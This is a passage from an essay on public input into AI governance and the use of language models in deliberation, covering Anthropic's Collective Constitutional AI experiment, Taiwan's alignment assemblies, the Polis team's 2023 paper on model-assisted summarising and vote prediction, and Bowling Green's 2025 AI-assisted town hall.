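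The experiment had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. According to the company's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, it led to one additional principle, on respect for disability rights. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 came from a more conventional process. In the acknowledgements of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers and list several Claude models among the contributors, but don't mention the public. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that two of the fifteen named outside reviewers were Catholic clergy.

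The new document is also much longer, at more than 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words). People voting on 140-character statements could hardly write a document like that, but they could still vote on its most contested provisions or tell the drafters which questions it should answer.

### Combining Polis with people chosen by lot

Audrey Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project introduced alignment assemblies in 2023, TIME reported. In these assemblies, the public gives input on how AI should behave or be governed, either online, in person or both. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the Anthropic experiment as one way of doing this. Tang planned something closer to a citizens' assembly for Taiwan, with a Polis conversation in June and face-to-face meetings in July, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry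 of Digital Affairs.

The two methods make up for each other's weaknesses. Organisers can use an open Polis conversation to find the issues at little expense and see which of them divide people. A smaller group, chosen by lot, can then study the divisive issues, question experts and decide what to do when two popular demands conflict. The organisers could also put the group's draft recommendations on Polis to see whether people outside the group accept them.

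The process is weakest between the stages, when someone has to reduce hundreds of statements to an agenda that a few dozen or a few hundred people can discuss. That person can drop an inconvenient issue without anyone noticing. Publishing the full Polis results helps because outsiders can compare them with the agenda, but letting the members chosen by lot add their own issues would help more.

Taiwan held a large assembly of this kind in 2024, after deepfake advertisements had spread online scams. Tang described it in a talk that archive.tw published. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do. It chose 447 respondents who together matched the make-up of the population, and they deliberated at tables of ten. Tang said that AI only facilitated the discussion, and that participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea could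 go forward.

This is deliberation in the demanding sense, because people had to give reasons and answer objections. The rule also gave the most stubborn person at each table a lot of power. The phone numbers were random, but the people who answered weren't a random sample, so the 447 may have been unusually interested in the subject even if they matched the population by age and region. Taiwan's parliament passed a law against online fraud that July. But the government had called the assembly because it already wanted to act, so the law alone doesn't show how much influence the participants had.

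The model can also work on a larger scale. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) point to the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined a multilingual website, four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, and several national panels. Five million people visited the website and 700,000 took part in events. Landemore and colleagues propose a global assembly on AI alongside local ones.

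Megill may not share these views, which are those of Tang and Tang's co-authors. The random sample that Megill and colleagues proposed in 2022 would vote on statements rather than meet. Tang and Megill do seem to share a starting point. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (October 2026), Frazier introduced an interview with Tang by arguing that polls give only broad indications of how people may judge proposals to regulate AI. That argument is Frazier's rather than Tang's, but it closely resembles Megill's complaint about polls.

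### Who sets the question, who takes part and who decides

Whether these exercises give people good reason to accept the resulting rules depends on who controlled them.

| Exercise | Who set the question | Who took part | Duty to follow the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI, though teams could write their own | At least 500 people per project | None |
| Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | Anthropic | 1,002 Americans who followed news about AI | None |
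| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | The government | 447 people who had answered a text message | None known |

The developers asked narrow questions. Participants could say how a chatbot should behave, but not whether a company should build a more powerful model, how quickly, or who should profit. OpenAI acknowledged that the public could usefully consider wider issues, including AI's economic impact, but left them out of its programme. Landemore advised that programme, according to Landemore and colleagues. Landemore has since called for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to consider how fast development should go (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that a global process of in-person meetings would be best if there were a few years to organise it, but that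 there may not be enough time.

Participation is a problem even for the narrow questions, because people all over the world use these models. Huang and colleagues are careful not to claim that their sample represents the American public, let alone people in other countries.

The hardest question is whether the result binds anyone. Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024). At the bottom, an organisation decides alone. One step up, a democratic process informs the decision, but the organisation still makes it. At higher levels, the process makes binding decisions, and eventually it also controls matters such as when to hold a consultation and what to cover. By this standard, the OpenAI and Anthropic exercises were one step above the bottom, because they informed the companies but left them free to ignore the results.

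Critics suspect that this suits the companies. VentureBeat asked whether OpenAI's programme was more than public relations, and OpenAI had listed "participation washing", meaning consultation for show, among the dangers. Lee's reasons for the work make the suspicion plausible. If public input improves sales and keeps legislators calm, the company benefits from asking even when it ignores the answers. Lee also recognised that ChatGPT's free version depends on the decision of whoever has the power to withdraw it. Public consultations have a similar weakness, because a company can stop holding them.

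There are good reasons not to make a first experiment binding. Nobody knew whether the training would work, and a thousand Americans have no obvious right to decide how a chatbot behaves in Kenya or Japan. Anthropic was also unusually open, publishing its data and explaining its doubtful choices. But it wrote in a policy memo, also called *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), that the method increases accountability as well as transparency. The accountability claim goes too far, because accountability requires someone who can demand an answer and impose a penalty if none comes. After the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2023, Tang said the main idea was that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, though the report on the survey was still unfinished.

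Developers could keep the final decision but promise, before a consultation starts, to answer every recommendation that passes a set threshold, give reasons for any they reject, and let an outside body choose the questions. A permanent institution might do this better than a series of experiments. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves the details open.

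Megill is not known to have said whether public input should bind an AI developer. The closest he comes is the claim, in the jointly written 2022 paper, that officials "cannot refuse" public results. That claim is even less convincing for companies, whose customers can leave but can't vote the management out. Companies also face commercial pressure not to be bound. In the abstract of *Inside OpenAI’s Plan to Make AI More ‘Democratic’*, Perrigo cites competition in the industry as a reason to doubt that public input will ever be binding.

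## What language models may do in a deliberation

When Megill and colleagues began building Polis in 2012, they decided against software that analyses language. They thought it missed too much nuance in short texts, while simple statistics on votes were more robust and easier to explain. By June 2023 they had changed their minds. Small and colleagues wrote in the paper on Polis and language models that the models had crossed "a critical threshold". Megill is the last of the paper's nine authors, three of whom worked at Anthropic, so the statement is joint and not his alone.

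The paper ranks six uses of language models by feasibility and risk.

| Use, from lowest to highest risk | Tested in 2023? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting statements into topics | Yes | Missing the context |
| Summarising | Yes | Inventing details or favouring one side |
| Moderating | No | Silencing unusual or unpolished views |
| Choosing which statement to show next | Only in part | Showing different groups different statements, which skews the totals |
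| Drafting statements that might find consensus | Yes | Nudging people towards an artificial agreement |
| Predicting votes | Yes | Misrepresenting people, or replacing them |

The team ran the tests on data from Bowling Green's 2018 Polis conversation, which asked residents what should change to make the area a better place to live. Nobody showed those residents the topics, summaries, drafted statements or predictions. The results come from the 2018 votes and the researchers' reading of what the models wrote.

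### Topics and summaries

Claude could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so Small and colleagues gave it statements in batches of 50 and then asked it to merge the lists of topics from each batch. Claude arranged the topics in two levels without being told to, under headings such as infrastructure and public services. The team writes that the topics matched what they expected from their own analysis, which is a loose test.

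Merging also lost detail. An intermediate list included the opioid crisis, mental health services, and support for LGBTQ+ people and immigrants. The final list replaced the first two with "Healthcare" and the others with "Marginalized groups", which appeared next to pollution and animal control.

The first summaries were vague too. According to one, the more progressive of the two opinion groups "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". A mayor couldn't tell from this whether these residents wanted more treatment, longer sentences or neither. The team then tried a newer version of Claude that could read 100,000 tokens, enough for every statement and each group's votes on it. According to the new summary, the progressive group leaned towards treating addiction as a health issue, and the conservative group towards harsher sentences for drug users.

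Small and colleagues call these results "far superior". But they changed the model and the instructions as well as the amount of text, so it is unclear how much the longer context window contributed. They also report no ratings by outside readers.

Claude's summary, the better one, seems to contain a mistake. One participant had written that local schools should help with a pension crisis "by learning to live with budget cuts". In the summary, the conservative group favoured "schools helping address budget cuts", which sounds as if the group wanted schools to help solve the problem of cuts rather than accept them.

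Participants would be good at catching mistakes like this, and Small and colleagues planned to show each opinion group a short account of its own position on one topic and ask for feedback, which developers could also use to train the model. The idea comes from mediators, who repeat back what each side has told them until that side feels understood. The team also had Claude rate, from one to five, how well a summary covered each statement, so that a human editor could see what was missing. The ratings matter because most members of a group might approve a summary that leaves out a minority of the group.

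### Measuring a model's political leaning

A summary can also be accurate sentence by sentence and still emphasise one side's concerns. To see whether Claude leaned towards one side, the team asked it to vote on every statement in the Bowling Green conversation and recorded the probabilities it gave to agree, disagree and pass. They then compared these with each group's votes on the same statement:

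Similarity = 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance

This distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. Suppose Claude gives "agree" 80 per cent and "disagree" 20 per cent. A group that split 60 to 40 then has a similarity of 0.81, and a group that split 20 to 80 has a similarity of 0.47.

Claude's votes differed from those of both groups but were closer to the progressive group's (p = 1.86 × 10⁻⁴). If Claude had been equally close to both, a gap this large would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tries. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap.

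A model that votes like progressives won't necessarily write summaries that favour them, just as a left-wing journalist can report a conservative meeting fairly. The team didn't test whether a model's votes predict bias in its summaries. The result also comes from an early 2023 model, and later models may lean differently. Organisers can repeat the test on any model before they use it to write a report.

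### Moderating and drafting

The paper takes a new position on moderation: "Moderators should only remove abusive content". The Polis team had previously advised moderators to remove duplicates and off-topic statements as well. But over the years it saw moderators delete reasonable statements that challenged the assumptions behind the organiser's question. The team also worried that moderators would keep the more polished of two similar statements and so silence people from marginalised communities. Under the new approach, a language model would queue possible abuse for a person to review, and everything else would appear immediately.

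By contrast, moderators in Anthropic's public constitution experiment, also in 2023, removed most of the statements. The paper's rule works better for a town that wants to know what its residents think than for a developer that needs a list of usable instructions, but it is a large departure for a project that Anthropic staff helped run.

Keeping duplicates tires voters and gives subjects with many similar statements more influence on the map of opinion, which a determined group could exploit. Small and colleagues suggest giving similar statements less weight and showing each person fewer of them. But when they tried to detect similarity with embeddings, which turn the meaning of a text into numbers, a statement and its opposite came out almost identical. Software would therefore need the votes as well, or it might treat "build the road" and "don't build the road" as duplicates.

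Facilitators of Polis conversations sometimes add a statement to test whether it has wide support. Claude drafted six of these from a general summary of the Bowling Green conversation. One included the line "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". Hardly anyone would vote against that, so it would get a high consensus score, but it gives officials nothing to act on. Small and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't assess the drafts without live participants. They also tried rewording statements to appeal to the other side, but report poor results.

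Other researchers have since tested AI drafting with human participants. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built in 2024 to find common ground. Participants endorsed its statements more often than statements by human mediators, and it wrote them in seconds rather than minutes. It generates many possible statements and chooses among them by simulating an election among the participants. Real people then make the final judgment on the winning statement.

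That is good evidence that a model can write a statement people accept, but weaker evidence about deliberation. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that in systems of this kind, people rate what the model wrote instead of deliberating with one another.

Organisers also have to decide when to tell people that a model wrote a statement, since knowing this may change how they vote. Small and colleagues suggest either announcing that the conversation contains model-written statements but identifying them only after it ends, or identifying each one as soon as the participant has voted on it. They leave open how many model-written statements a conversation should include.

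### Predicting votes

Nobody has time to vote on every statement in a large conversation, but a language model could predict the missing votes. The team gave a model with no special training up to 30 of a resident's previous votes and asked it whether that person would agree with another statement.

The predictions were almost perfectly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70 per cent chance of agreement, people agree about 70 per cent of the time. The model was also at least 90 per cent confident in most cases, so it was usually right. But the team doesn't compare it with a simpler method, such as assuming that people vote like the rest of their opinion group. That might have worked well too, given that Megill called voting on Polis "incredibly deterministic" in 2018.

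Good calibration overall can hide serious errors about a minority. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with a statement, and 855 of 900 typical residents agree, along with 45 of 100 recent immigrants. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, because 900 of the 1,000 people agree, but its estimate for the immigrants is twice their actual rate of agreement. Small and colleagues recognise this danger for people whose views don't fit the usual ideological patterns.

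Their firmest limit is therefore that organisers should use predictions "only to amplify participants' voices, never to replace them". They reject replacement "on both ethical and performance grounds". They cite the risk of bias, and also argue that taking part helps people understand one another, gives them confidence in public life and brings new leaders forward. They fear that people would lose faith in deliberation if "simulacrums designed by a very different population" replaced participants. Megill signed this statement and has no known separate one on the subject.

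In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model is amplifying participants or replacing them. If people cast 5 per cent of the votes and a model predicts the other 95 per cent, most of the result comes from the model, even though every participant is real. The paper suggests publishing the actual and predicted totals side by side, with error margins, or including only predictions with high confidence. It would be safer to use predictions only to decide which statement to show someone next, and to report only the votes that people cast. Even then, personalising the statements would require care, because opinion groups that see different statements are harder to compare.

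### Simulated citizens

A fully simulated public would be cheap and available at any hour. Novelli and colleagues (2026) make a fairly modest case for it, proposing "digital twins" of deliberative institutions that would let researchers try out ways of selecting participants or running discussions before a government adopts them. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a paper on using language model agents in urban planning, cites their work and that of Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, who reported in *Nature* in August 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

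Small and colleagues would allow much of this. They support simulated conversations for testing software, training facilitators and forming hypotheses to check with real people, partly because few cities are willing to host democratic experiments. They reject using simulations to learn what the public thinks. Their example of a government going too far is Romania's Ion, a system that collected opinions from social media and reported them to the prime minister.

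*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) supports that distinction. It compares simulated discussions with a real deliberative poll, in which organisers survey people before and after they discuss an issue. It finds that looking like a deliberation, matching the population's opinions, and changing positions in response to other participants are separate properties. A simulated meeting full of thoughtful arguments could therefore get the public's views wrong, or its participants could change position for reasons unrelated to what the others argued.

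*The Deliberative Deficit* goes further and argues that simulated deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind", because language models don't bring a real diversity of perspectives to a discussion, don't learn to integrate different perspectives when prompted, and tend to drift back towards their default opinions.

Models can also wrongly predict how people will react. For *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), researchers used a model to make news more acceptable across party lines, then repeated the study with 176 simulated Republicans, each given the age, gender, race, media trust and other traits of a real participant. The model overestimated how well its own changes would work. The study covered one task and used OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model, so it doesn't contradict the finding that models can predict the results of many experiments.

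Better models may overcome some of these problems by simulating citizens more accurately. The objection that deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part would still apply, because even a perfect simulation of an argument between a landlord and a tenant would leave the real landlord and tenant unchanged.

### Bowling Green in 2025

Bowling Green tested these ideas again in early 2025. Warren County, which includes the city, expects its population to double over 25 years and wanted residents to help plan for it. Town halls weren't working well. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told PBS that a meeting might draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. The county worked with Innovation Engine, a local consultancy, and Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google. The Computational Democracy Project was also a partner, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly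 8000 residents' ideas*.

For just over a month, anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could post ideas and vote on Polis. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas, nearly 8,000 participants and more than a million votes. Jigsaw calls it the largest town hall in American history, although participants mostly voted on a website. PBS puts participation at about 10 per cent of Bowling Green's residents, compared with 3 per cent in 2018. The real rate was lower because the consultation was open to the whole county.

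Google's Gemini models sorted the ideas into topics and subtopics, summarised each subtopic, and combined the summaries into an overview. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* explains that the software used the votes to find areas of agreement and disagreement. StateScoop reports nearly unanimous support for bringing in more medical specialists, so that patients don't have to travel to Nashville, and for reusing empty shops before building new ones. These specific proposals are much more useful to a planner than Claude's general reference to a thriving community.

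The process kept to the most important limit set in 2023, because real residents wrote the ideas and their votes determined what counted as agreement. They cast about 125 votes each on nearly 4,000 ideas, so around 97 per cent of the possible votes were missing. The temptation to predict missing votes will grow in consultations of this size.

It is less clear that the organisers followed the paper's other advice. Jigsaw's guide sets out seven steps, from defining goals to sharing the report, and none of them has participants check the summaries of their own views or measures the model's political leaning. Jigsaw did survey participants afterwards, asking whether they felt heard, among other things, but the guide gives figures only for local leaders. Ninety per cent of the leaders surveyed said they understood the community's wishes better, and they estimated that the report had saved them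 an average of 28 days of work. Leaders could have liked the report this much even if it had misrepresented some residents. Jigsaw had built and tested the tool only for English, although the organisers advertised in several languages.

The Computational Democracy Project has since developed Polis 2.0, a version for much larger conversations that uses language models to name topics and draft reports. This could save most of the dozens of hours of expert work that each conversation used to need. But without an expert, an error such as a garbled summary of a statement about school budgets could go unnoticed, so the participants' check becomes more important. On an undated page, the project warns that millions of participants would also make moderation significantly harder, which is another reason to limit it to abuse. Megill is not known to have published an assessment of the 2025 consultation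 or of how well Polis 2.0 meets the 2023 paper's conditions.

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali would set a different limit. They argue that language models can help people inform themselves, organise and hold leaders to account, but should not be used in formal democratic decisions. In their view, some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and not just for their results, and people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need fair, transparent procedures to settle disputes. A model that condenses thousands of opinions into one recommendation gives some concerns more weight than others, and the people who lose out can't easily inspect or challenge that weighting.

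Their objection does not rule out Bowling Green's report as long as the report remains advice. Volunteer groups were to write the county's plan, and local organisations had promised only to review the findings. But an official with a summary that a model produced in minutes has little reason to read 3,940 ideas, and a planning commission could end up voting on the model's version of what residents want. Leaving the final vote to humans is therefore not enough to keep the model out of the formal decision. Officials would also need to consult the original statements and votes before they act, and residents would need a way to correct the summary in time to affect the decision.
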